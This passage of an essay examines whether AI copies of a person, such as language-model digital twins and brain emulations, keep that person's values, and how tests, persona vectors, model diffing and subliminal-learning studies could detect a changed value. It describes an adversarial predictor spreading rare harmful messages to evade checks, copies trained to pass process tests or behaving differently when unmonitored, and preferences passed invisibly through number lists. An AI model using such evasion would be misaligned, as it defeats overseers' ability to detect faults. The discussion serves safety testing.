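The twins also gave more favorable answers about technology than people did. They objected less to hiring algorithms and considered targeted advertising less of a privacy violation. In one study, people and twins rated the creativity of ideas written by people and by twins. Without knowing the source, people rated the twins' ideas higher, and the twins rated people's ideas higher. When the researchers revealed the source, people gave lower ratings to AI ideas, and twins gave lower ratings to human ideas.

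A study on sharing news comes closest to measuring how much of one value is given up for another. Participants chose among articles that differed in headline, source, type of content, political slant and number of likes, so they often had to accept less of one feature to get more of another. The headline mattered most to people. It mattered much less to the twins, which gave the number of likes as much weight as the headline and gave political slant far more weight than people did. The twins also favoured trustworthy sources, while people did not. A twin with these weights would often share the same article as the person it imitates, but would choose differently when an entertaining headline came from an untrustworthy source.

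Some of this may be due to a bias toward socially desirable answers. Correlations were lower on questions where one answer would make the respondent look better, and the twins seemed to choose that answer more often than their originals did. People also show this bias in surveys, but a faithful twin would show it only to the same degree as its original.

Hyper-rationality is the tendency of an imitation to show more knowledge and better reasoning than the original. The twins' prompt instructed the model to allow for human limitations, uncertainty and biases, but the twins were still hyper-rational. Their answers showed much more knowledge of surcharges than people's did, and they were more likely to pick the answer that experts in quantitative reasoning recommend. They also didn't show the attraction effect, which people in the study did. For example, if shoppers are choosing between a cheap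 phone and a better, more expensive one, adding a phone that costs as much as the better one but is slightly worse makes the better one more popular, even though hardly anybody wants the added phone. Peng and colleagues also list the compromise effect, a pull towards the middle option, among the twins' failures, but in their detailed results people didn't show that effect either.

The twins failed in the opposite way on famous experiments. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, and organ donation is the classic example. The twins showed a strong default effect there, but their originals showed none. In a less familiar test about green electricity, only the originals showed the effect. Reminders to consider accuracy made the twins more discerning about which headlines to share, as earlier publications would predict, but had no reliable effect on people. On these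 questions, the twins reproduced published findings rather than the participants' responses, probably because GPT-4.1 had learned those findings from its training text.

When asked to consider the other side of an issue, the twins changed their attitudes less than people did, although the researchers had suspected that a model trained to be obedient would follow survey instructions too eagerly. Writing about gratitude or a lack of control affected the twins' reported feelings more than people's. The 68 experts who predicted results for five of the experiments predicted people's results well, but in three of the five, the twins' result fell outside the range of their predictions.

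On average, the twins judged the fairness of targeting customers by demographic group much as people did, and they ranked advertising practices by intrusiveness in nearly the same order. In the advertising study, though, individuals' scores barely correlated with those of their twins.

Newer models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data. The best result still came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, set to give its most probable answer, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Centaur did worse than the GPT models, perhaps because it is built on an older Llama or because the questions were so different from its training data. More capability alone doesn't seem to be enough, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't beat GPT-4.1, though stronger models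 released since then could do better.

### Why other twin studies look better

Two earlier projects reported more encouraging results. In *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. According to Peng and colleagues, these twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took it again. The other project, Twin-2K-500, collected the 500 answers that Peng and colleagues later used, and its twins reached 88% on a similar measure.

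Such percentages allow for people's own inconsistency, but they don't show how much of the score comes from information about the person. The Twin-2K-500 project didn't compare its twins with a model that had only demographic facts. In the later study, GPT-4.1 with no personal information achieved 98% of the full twin's accuracy. The earlier tests also used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training text. The Twin-2K-500 twins replicated only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

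Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it differently. For each person, they correlated the person's answers with the twin's across many questions. Peng and colleagues calculated a correlation for each question, across people. The example below uses invented answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and a model that gives the same answers whichever person it is imitating.

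| Statement | Administrator | Colleague | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in pain should get painkillers | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Visitors should pay to enter | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wards should share their nurses | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Across the statements in each column, the model's answers have a correlation of 0.98 with the administrator's and 0.96 with the colleague's. These correlations are high only because almost everyone favours painkillers and dislikes entry fees. Across the two people in each row, the model's answers have no correlation with theirs, because it never distinguishes between them. Its answers therefore don't show who supports sharing nurses and who opposes it, the one statement on which the two really disagree.

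A two-hour interview may still reveal things about a person that a questionnaire misses, but outside researchers can't check this because the data aren't public. It is also unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. The 85% figure is hard to interpret until someone compares interview-based twins with a model that knows nothing about the person.

### Which differences concern values

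A difference in values should remain when the person and the copy have the same facts and understand the question the same way. Few of these studies tested this directly, so the last column of the table below contains judgements rather than results.

| Difference from people | Found by | What it probably concerns |
|---|---|---|
| More altruistic or public-spirited | Cheung and colleagues; Peng and colleagues | Values |
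| Stronger preference for inaction | Cheung and colleagues, with related results in *Do no harm* | Values |
| Different weights when sharing news | Peng and colleagues | Values |
| More support for regulating fees | Peng and colleagues | Values or knowledge |
| Better factual knowledge | Peng and colleagues | Knowledge |
| Famous effects that the participants lacked | Peng and colleagues | Knowledge of published research |
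| Answers that depend on wording or labels | Cheung and colleagues; Oh and Demberg | Neither |

Differences in values can be hard to separate from differences in knowledge. The twins supported regulation of fees more than the participants they were modeled on, but they also knew far more about the fees. If people who learn how the fees work become more supportive of regulation, the twins may have the same values and better information. Researchers could test this by teaching the participants the facts and asking them again. The same doubt applies to a study on recommendation algorithms, where the twins understood the algorithms better and also wanted more control over them. It applies less to the donors who gave to both parties, because the participants and the twins had the same description of the donors.

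Whether hyper-rationality counts as a defect depends on what the copy is for. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's mental shortcuts often work well, and argues that deciding which ones a model should have is an ethical choice. Someone building an adviser has to make that choice, but an imitation should have the same shortcuts as the person it imitates. Without them, it will sometimes make decisions that person would not have wanted.

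The lean towards altruism is the best supported of the differences in values. It appeared in both designs, with different models, questions and research teams. The preference for inaction appeared in three of Cheung and colleagues' studies, but it doesn't clearly extend to the twins. Accepting a default is also a form of inaction, and the twins accepted the default on green electricity less readily than their originals did. The bias towards inaction may be limited to moral questions, or to the models that Cheung and colleagues tested.

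These two tendencies could conflict in a copy of the administrator. If the hospital built the copy from a chatbot, greater altruism might lead it to do more for silent patients than she does, while omission bias would make it slow to move the nurse to them. Which tendency had more effect could depend on where the nurse was that morning, a factor the administrator never considered.

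## Imitations built from brain data

Some of the distortions in language models seem to come from chatbot training, so a hospital might try to avoid them by copying the administrator's brain instead of her words. A perfect whole brain emulation would keep her values, but every known way of building one leaves gaps in the measurements, and researchers fill many of them with machine learning.

### How to build an emulation

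Zanichelli and colleagues describe three stages in building a computer model of an animal's brain. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, ideally also switching some on or off to see how the others respond. After it dies, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they build a computer model with the same connections and adjust its parameters until its activity matches the recordings.

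The map gives the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each neuron, as Mineault explains. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from earlier research or fit them to recordings. A detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. A model of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would then have about four quadrillion. Recordings often contain too little information to determine so many parameters, so fitting can produce several incompatible solutions.

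Machine learning already traces neurons through brain images and helps fit model parameters. Schons hopes it will also learn to predict how a neuron behaves from how it looks, much as it learned to turn speech into text. A 2021 study gives this some support, finding that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. The method would be most needed for humans, because recording every neuron in a living human brain may be impossible.

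But the predictor would have to learn from brains other than the administrator's, and Schons expects researchers to need primates or laboratory-grown human tissue. Where the administrator's scan was ambiguous, the predictor would probably fill in whatever was typical. Digital twins made from questionnaires had a similar fault, resembling their demographic profiles more than the people they imitated. An emulation might lose whatever makes the administrator unusual, although nobody can check this until such a predictor exists.

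### Copying the wiring or copying the behaviour

A fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 relies almost entirely on structure. Mineault explains that every neuron has the same settings and fires when its summed inputs reach a threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses, positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit, multiplied by a single constant that the researchers found by trial and error. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, activating this crude model's sugar-sensing neurons still correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding.

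Some advocates of uploading propose recording a mouse's behaviour instead of modelling most of its biology. They would fill its enclosure with cameras and sensors, then train a network to control a digital mouse until it behaves like the real one. They argue that a rich enough record of a brain's inputs and outputs indirectly encodes the computation in between. But the result would be a learned imitation like any other, and many different sets of values can fit the same record of behaviour.

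Other projects mix the two approaches, which makes their results hard to interpret. Mineault looked into the online demonstrations of September 2026, including one of a virtual fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its creator said the system was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, which Mineault says makes the connectome irrelevant.

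Interfering with the model is a good way to tell how much the wiring contributes. If silencing a neuron stops a structural model from feeding, silencing the same neuron in a real fly should stop the fly too. A network trained only on behaviour has no matching neuron to silence. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to adopt these tests because predicting activity isn't enough to show that a model works like the original.

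### Where the science stands

The table shows what researchers had achieved by late 2025, according to Schons and to Zanichelli and colleagues. The recording column gives the approximate share of neurons recorded at single-cell resolution.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recorded | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | 50% | Simulated body moves towards chemicals |
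| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Imaged, tracing unfinished | 80% | Swimming in response to visual motion |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | 1% | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex | 1–2% | 52,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly unchecked | Close to 0% | Whole brain, with connections estimated from MRI |

Schons says it is trivial to tell any of these digital animals from the real one. Even the worm's simulated behaviour is limited and often inaccurate.

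In March 2026, Eon Systems claimed to have done much better by connecting Shiu's fly model to a virtual body. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, put the fly's "behavioural accuracy" at 91%. Neuroscientists from Montreal and Harvard told The Verge that the company's blog post didn't provide enough evidence. When The Decoder covered the claim, Eon had not released the part that connected the brain to the body. The virtual body came from a project that, according to Schons, uses its own control methods for walking and grooming. Without the unreleased part, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the movement came from the emulated brain.

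The male fly map behind the September demonstrations may make such claims easier to test. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body. But Mineault thinks running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

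The most ambitious human model is based on the mathematician Jianfeng Feng, who led the work. His team used an MRI scan of his brain to guide the density of the model's neurons and their connections. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. The team converted its activity into a predicted brain scan and found a moderate correlation with Feng's real scans. Each point in such a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds, so the match is almost no evidence of whether the model shares Feng's priorities.

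Nobody seems to have tested a human value in an emulation yet. Schons's guide covers all the animals in the table and describes no such test. Any account of how emulation would affect values is therefore an inference from what the models leave out.

### How values could change while memory survives

Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that tracing programs miss some synapses, and that the missing connections could erase memories. The administrator's colleagues would soon notice if her emulation had forgotten their names, but missing chemistry could be harder to spot.

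Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how neurons respond to other signals, and they act more slowly and broadly than ordinary synapses. Existing models mostly omit them, along with hormones and the glial cells that support neurons. There is good evidence that this chemistry affects thinking. For example, Linssen and Koene cite a common gene variant that affects the breakdown of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and is associated with better working memory. This evidence concerns skill rather than values. An emulation without the right chemistry might talk and remember like the person it copies but care less about other people's distress. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one, since exhausted people often lose patience while they can still speak normally.

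A model could fit the recordings perfectly and still have this fault. Suppose one of the administrator's neurons responds to a patient's cry with strength *s* × (1 + *m*), where *s* is the incoming signal and *m* is the level of a stress hormone. If *m* was 1 throughout the recordings, a model that always responds with 2 × *s* makes no errors on them. When *m* rises to 3 in a bad influenza winter, her neuron responds with 4 × *s*, but the model still responds with 2 × *s*.

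Real brain recordings are narrow. They last minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely, so this part of the worry about narrow data is well supported. Nobody knows whether the undetermined parameters matter for values.

Wrong learning rules could change values more gradually. The best evidence comes from animals, which learn to dislike a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if the sickness follows within minutes. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum identified a likely mechanism, two molecular changes in the insular cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A model could fit a few minutes of brain activity without including these changes, and the emulated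 animal would then probably never learn the dislike.

This shows that slow chemistry can shape what an animal wants. It is unknown whether concern for other people depends on similar processes. If it does, an emulation with the wrong rules might match the administrator on its first day but become less like her over the following months, as small differences in what it learned led to larger ones.

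### Choosing the level of detail by tests

Linssen and Koene assume that whole brain emulation will eventually work, and ask how detailed an emulation needs to be. More detail requires more resources. Halving the time step of a simulation typically doubles the computation, for instance, but a step that is too long makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't. They propose settling such choices by testing, because there are too many to settle by theory. The administrator and her emulation would take the same tests, and the emulation's "fidelity" would be how closely its results matched hers. Builders would look for the design with the highest fidelity their resources allowed. The emulation should match her results even where they are poor, so if she is dyslexic, it should be too.

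The battery would compare firing patterns as well as performance on mazes, planning puzzles, memory tasks and questions about the person's own past. Most of these tests measure skill or memory. Linssen and Koene also mention tests of personality, social cognition and prosocial behaviour, but don't name any test of moral choice.

A personality questionnaire would be weak evidence that the administrator's values had survived unchanged, because the emulation would remember how she used to describe herself. Linssen and Koene require tests to be valid, which includes predicting what people do in real life. By that standard, a test of prosocial behaviour would belong in the battery only if it helped predict decisions like hers about the wards.

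They also expect a person's personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, simply because living without a biological body is such a large change. They therefore suggest testing the emulation immediately, before its new life has had much effect. This would help isolate faults in the copying, but it is the worst time to detect a faulty learning rule. Later tests could detect drift but couldn't easily show whether the rule or the experience of being uploaded caused it.

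When builders simplify a model to save computation, they may also lose traits that the battery doesn't test. If a model with less detailed chemistry gets the same scores, builders following the method would choose it, even if the more detailed chemistry made the administrator care about silent patients. Linssen and Koene accept that even a comprehensive battery is a "necessary, but not sufficient" check.

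### Emulation without understanding

Many supporters of emulation hope to copy a brain without knowing how it works. They would measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, connect simulated neurons according to a map of the brain's connections, and run the result. Sceptics doubt that this is possible, and one of their examples is the release of breast milk. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. Although these neurons are unusually easy to study and researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, it took decades to build a model that produced the pulses from the properties of single cells. In that model, published in 2008, the pulses depended on the neurons releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

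The brain may contain many such oddities. The thalamus has synapses that join three neurons instead of two. Neurons can store information by changing which genes are active, and many receptors set off chains of reactions that can alter a cell in almost any way, over almost any length of time. Someone who doesn't know what a part of the brain does can't easily tell which of these details to measure. If the simulation then behaves wrongly, they won't know what is missing.

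This objection seems particularly strong for values. The oxytocin researchers could at least count pulses, but nobody knows what pattern of activity corresponds to giving a sedated patient full weight, so nobody could check whether a simulation contained it. The objection is weaker against emulation in general, because the sceptics think it might succeed if researchers first worked out what each part does.

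The method that sceptics consider most likely to work, which depends on understanding the copy's parts, is also dangerous because it makes it easiest to change someone's values on purpose. If a copy of a kind and clever person were an unreadable block of numbers that broke whenever anyone changed it, people could do little with it except run it. Engineers who understood its parts could give it a cortex ten times as large, or replace its ordinary drives with a drive to raise a company's share price.

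### Could brain data make AI safer?

The hopeful argument is that many faithful emulations of a trustworthy person could run faster than any biological brain and work on making other AI systems safe. A more modest hope, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among the motives for brain emulation, is that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values.

Opponents reply that emulation research will produce useful pieces long before it produces a whole person. AI developers could take a learning rule from the human cortex and leave out whatever makes people care about one another. Using machine learning to fill the gaps adds to the problem, because it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to be humane. On this view, emulation research does harm at every stage until it fully succeeds, which is unlikely.

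Much depends on how useful a partial emulation would be. Few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. Opponents say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet come close enough to emulation. Some people who worry about AI make an exception for maps of the brain's wiring, which they think could help safety research without revealing how the brain learns. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has produced a partial emulation powerful enough to matter.

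In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls that he took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought that transferring thought and behaviour directly from brains into AI models might bring the models closer to human values, but he is now less certain because AI is developing so quickly. His optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and his conservative estimate is 20 to 50 years later.

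## Tests that can reveal a changed value

The most direct way to check any of these imitations is to use it to predict what the person will do, then compare the prediction with what she does. Language models are convenient for this because multiplying the probabilities they give to each word of a memo gives the probability of the whole memo. When the administrator writes a memo, the hospital can calculate the probability her copy gave it.

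### How many answers from a real person?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (MIRI, 2018), Yudkowsky estimated how many human answers it would take to expose a copy that is almost always honest. He was examining a scheme he understood Christiano to favour, in which developers would train a million AI systems to predict people, find cases where the predictions diverge, check those cases against a real person, and discard the systems that did badly.

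Yudkowsky imagined a group of copies that exchange a quadrillion messages. A bad predictor targets a billion of them and gives a harmful replacement for each a probability of one in a million, so about a thousand harmful messages get through. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the predictor must take that millionth from the messages a person might really send. Each time a real person answers, the bad predictor has given the answer slightly less probability than an honest predictor did. The evidence against it is

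−ln(999,999 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.000001 nats.

A million answers therefore provide one nat. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which takes about 7 million answers. In Yudkowsky's example, each answer takes a person a day of thought, so 7 million answers would take about 19,000 years of work. He raised the figure to 14 million answers because, among a million predictors, some could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage through lucky bets. He suspected that the developers might need 14 million answers for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

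Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, "O(1)" answers per bad predictor would be enough, meaning a number that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. He called this a tricky but not frightening mathematical problem, and didn't set out a solution. He had also become pessimistic about training huge collections of predictors, and put more hope in verifying models and looking inside them. Yudkowsky said he might see a way to manage with fewer answers, but saw no obvious way to make this work for imperfect imitations. One difficulty is that harmless errors also count as evidence, so a copy that misjudges how the administrator opens her memos might fail long before one with a rare and dangerous fault.

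The figure of seven million applies to a fault that an intelligent adversary has spread as thinly as possible. Accidental faults can be much easier to find. The copy described earlier picks ward A only 50% of the time in hard trade-offs, where the administrator picks it 99% of the time. Each hard decision gives 0.637 nats of evidence, so about 11 of them are enough for odds of 1,000 to 1. Only one decision in every 1,000 is hard, so a hospital that waits for hard decisions to arise will need about 11,000 decisions in total. Asking the copy about hard trade-offs directly therefore saves far more work than any improvement in the statistics.

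### Designing a trade-off test

A good test concentrates on cases where the copy and the original would probably disagree. Take again the choice between preventing *a* hours of discomfort on the silent ward and *b* hours on the vocal one, where *w* is the weight given to an hour on the silent ward. Because people waver, a standard model of choice gives a probability instead of a fixed answer:

P(silent ward) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × a − b) / s)).

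*s* measures how much the chooser wavers. Let *a* be 10 and *s* be 0.5 for both the administrator and her copy, and let *w* be 1 for her and 0.9 for the copy. The last column gives the expected number of her answers needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 that they came from her rather than from someone with the copy's weights.

| Vocal ward (hours) | She picks the silent ward | Copy picks the silent ward | Answers needed |
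|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about 256,000 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 99.75% | about 4,700 |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | about 95 |
| 9.5 | 73% | 27% | about 15 |

The hospital doesn't know the copy's weight in advance, so it would need more than 15 answers. It could keep *a* at 10, vary *b* from 7 to 13, and find the value of *b* at which the administrator and the copy each switch wards. At that value, *w* equals *b* divided by *a*. If the administrator switches at 10 hours and the copy at 9, the copy gives silent patients nine-tenths of the weight she does.

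The hospital also has to decide which trade-offs to test. Copies answer quickly, so it can train several on different parts of her files, give them all thousands of imaginary mornings, and ask the administrator only about the cases where they disagree. Comparing predictors in this way is the most useful part of the scheme that Yudkowsky criticised, and it doesn't require a million of them. But the copies may all share a distortion, so nurses, relatives and former patients should suggest cases too, especially about people who seldom appear in the files.

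Each case needs a second version that differs in only one respect. For example, the patient with eight hours of pain can ring a bell in one version but not in the other. Both versions should state how much pain she is in, so that nobody mistakes a failure to recognise pain for a change in values.

The hospital should then repeat every case with the wards in a different order, new labels and reworded questions, to average out any bias towards a particular label or the word "no". The administrator should answer several of these versions too. If rewording changes her answers as much as the copy's, part of the copy's inconsistency accurately reproduces her own.

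Some test cases should be rare or strange, such as a flood, a strike, or an order from the board to close a ward. Training did least to determine the copy's behaviour in such cases, but the administrator may also have no settled view about them. One commenter under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* recommends training with situations in which the wanted goal diverges from other goals the AI might have, and ones in which nobody seems to be monitoring it. The advice applies equally to testing, since a copy might answer differently if it recognises a test than if it thinks a real nurse is waiting.

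The administrator's own inconsistency can be used to estimate how much of the copy's disagreement is noise. Suppose she answers 200 close cases, answers them again a month later, and changes her mind on 36. That makes her 82% consistent, about the same as the people in Peng and colleagues' study. The copy disagrees with her first answers on 40 cases, so by the total alone it matches them almost as well as her own second attempt does. But her changes split almost evenly, with 17 favouring the vocal ward and 19 the silent one, while 30 of the copy's 40 disagreements favour the vocal ward. If the copy's errors were equally likely to favour either ward, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one test in 450. This comparison works only if the cases lie evenly on both sides of her switching point. Otherwise, a copy that was just less consistent than she is could also appear to favour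 one ward.

A full test would have to cover many values. If 50 considerations can affect a staffing decision, the hospital can measure 49 of them against the remaining one, but only if they don't interact. At the usual false-alarm rate of one in 20, two or three of the 49 weights would look distorted even in a perfect copy, so the hospital should retest any suspicious weight on new cases.

Even a careful version of this test can't detect a change in something that nobody thought to vary. It also measures what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do on a busy ward. The original person must also be available to take the test. If the administrator has died, the hospital can only hold back some of her past decisions from training and test the copy on those, and few of them are likely to be close calls.

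### Watching how the work gets done

A copy can make the same choices as a person but arrive at them differently. Psychologists measure how someone does a task, rather than how well, with process features such as how often they switch choices after a loss. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) uses these features in a "Process Turing Test".

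Researchers gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology, to people and to AI agents. The people used web pages, and the agents worked from screenshots of the same pages. The data cover 97 people and 150 agent runs, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the tasks were the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The agents solved these about as well as people did, but clicked on the squares in noticeably different patterns.

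For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to tell people from agents and measured its success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. A classifier that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On the 13 tasks where people and agents had statistically similar results, the average AUC was 0.88 using process features and 0.55 using results alone.

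The 0.88 is impressive for tasks that take under a minute, but the contrast with 0.55 is less impressive. Results were bound to distinguish humans from machines poorly on tasks chosen because the results matched. On the other 17 tasks, results gave an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for process features. The classifier also had several process features per task but only one overall result, and some of those features, such as accuracy at each level of difficulty, are partial results. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that works on ways to prove someone is human and so has an interest in finding that process distinguishes machines from people.

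Two of the tasks come close to measuring values. In one, participants choose between money now and more money later, and in the other they accept or reject unfair offers. In the money task, people were told that there were no right or wrong answers and that they should choose whichever option they preferred, but the agents were told to reason about the trade-off. An agent that was more patient than people might therefore have been following its instructions. The agents also weren't asked to act like a person in the sample prompts, so the 0.88 reflects how assistants do the tasks in their own way.

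Centaur is a better example of an imitation. It works only with text, so Rmus and colleagues could test it on just three tasks: card sorting, gambling with four decks of cards, and turning over numbered tiles before deciding which row is higher. They also fine-tuned ordinary models of five sizes for these tasks. One method trained a model to predict people's individual choices. The other simulated whole runs during training and added a penalty for inhuman process features:

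loss = loss on individual choices + λ × the sum over features of weight × ((model's value − human average) / human spread)².

A new classifier, trained to distinguish people from unmodified models, then classified them all. The table gives the share of runs classified as human, first on the features used in training, then on other features of the same task, and finally on a task the model was not fine-tuned on. Distance is the gap between the model's average and the human average on each feature, divided by the typical spread and then averaged over the features.

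| System | Distance from people | Passed as human | Other features | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini and Claude | 1.07 to 1.65 | 0 to 8% | not reported | not reported |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% | 43% | not applicable |
| Trained on choices | 0.40 | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on choices and process | 0.22 | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Training a model on the measured features made it much harder to detect by those features, but barely harder to detect on another task. A hospital that published its process test would therefore risk getting copies that had learned to pass it. Keeping some features secret would help. So would inventing new tasks, which Rmus and colleagues suggest doing continually.

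The pass rates also depend as much on the classifier as on the models. The largest model trained on process features passed in 90.5% of runs, yet by the distance measure it was the least human of the five sizes trained that way. Centaur's 44% pass rate came from a classifier that had seen no examples of Centaur, and one trained to recognise it might detect it more often. Centaur differed most from people on card sorting, where Namazova and colleagues had also found shortcomings.

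The way a copy reaches its decisions can still give a clue about its values. If the administrator opens four patients' charts on each ward before deciding, while her copy opens four on the vocal ward and one on the silent ward, the hospital should check how much weight the copy gives silent patients. But a copy could open all eight charts and still count an hour of a silent patient's discomfort as nine-tenths of an hour. The training penalty has another drawback. It pulls models towards the human average, but the hospital wants to copy one particular person.

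### Looking inside the model

The hospital can't record every signal in its administrator's brain, but it can read every number inside her copy. When a language model processes text, each word produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these lists correspond to traits. Researchers can look for one by comparing the model's average activations when it displays the trait with those when it doesn't. The difference is a direction, *v*, and the score for any new activations *h* is

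trait score = h · v,

which means multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses three of these "persona vectors", for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers found them while investigating why narrow training, such as training on insecure code, can make a model behave badly in general. Adding one of the vectors to a model's activations caused the corresponding misbehaviour and subtracting it suppressed that misbehaviour, so the vectors influence what a model does. If fine-tuning on the administrator's files raised the sycophancy score, the hospital could find out before anyone used the copy.

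A single name like "evil" can cover behaviours that differ in important ways. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides evil behaviour into four types: harm as a means to an end, harm in reply to a challenge, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. In its data, harm in the name of an ideal is rare, and harm for pleasure grows early in training. Persona vectors keep changing throughout pre-training, mostly near the beginning, and different versions of a vector correspond to meaningfully different versions of the trait. A score taken with one model's vector may therefore measure something slightly different in another model.

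The hospital would also need a vector for a much narrower trait than evil. It could try to make one from pairs of memos that are identical except for whether the patient can complain. Even if that worked, a one-tenth reduction in concern might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between memos.

Model diffing compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and can be done without naming the changed trait beforehand. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A new feature might come from the fine-tuning or from showing the model different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how Bricken and colleagues separated these two causes in 2024. They started with an autoencoder for the base model and adapted it in stages, first to the base model run on the fine-tuning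 data, then to the fine-tuned model run on the base data, and finally to the fine-tuned model run on the fine-tuning data. Features that appeared only with the last combination probably came from fine-tuning.

More recent methods have found faults that researchers deliberately put into models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, built a shared dictionary of features for two versions of a model and prioritized directions that differ between them. They tested it on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs or a secret word, and report that it reliably found the directions causing the new behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched other methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next words. When a model had been fine-tuned on two unrelated topics, the method could separate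 the topics.

These tests involve fairly conspicuous changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) states its finding about narrow training in its title, but *Diff Mining* notes that earlier methods either require too much computation or struggle with more complex fine-tuning. Training on twenty years of memos would change a model in many ways at once, and one slightly reduced weight would be among the smallest changes.

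A more basic limit is that diffing compares a model with an earlier version of itself, not with the administrator it copies. If fine-tuning reduced the weight the model gives to silent patients, the change could have made the copy more faithful, since the base model may have given them more weight than she does. Nothing inside the model can show whether it did. The hospital could use diffing to decide which weights to test, but it would still need her answers to tell whether a change was a distortion.

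### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference can pass between models without a trace that a reader would notice, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

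van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. The effect varied a good deal. Students sometimes became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and a model called Ministral hardly changed at all. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate the number lists of a panda-loving teacher from neutral ones. Its AUC was 0.53, little better than guessing, so inspecting the training data in this way would have revealed almost nothing.

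Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its preference, and let *J* describe how much each output shifts when each parameter changes. On the number lists, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

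Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. To a first approximation, then, learning the teacher's numbers never pushes the student away from the teacher's parameters, and usually pushes it towards them, along with whatever else those parameters do. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* is different and the guarantee disappears.

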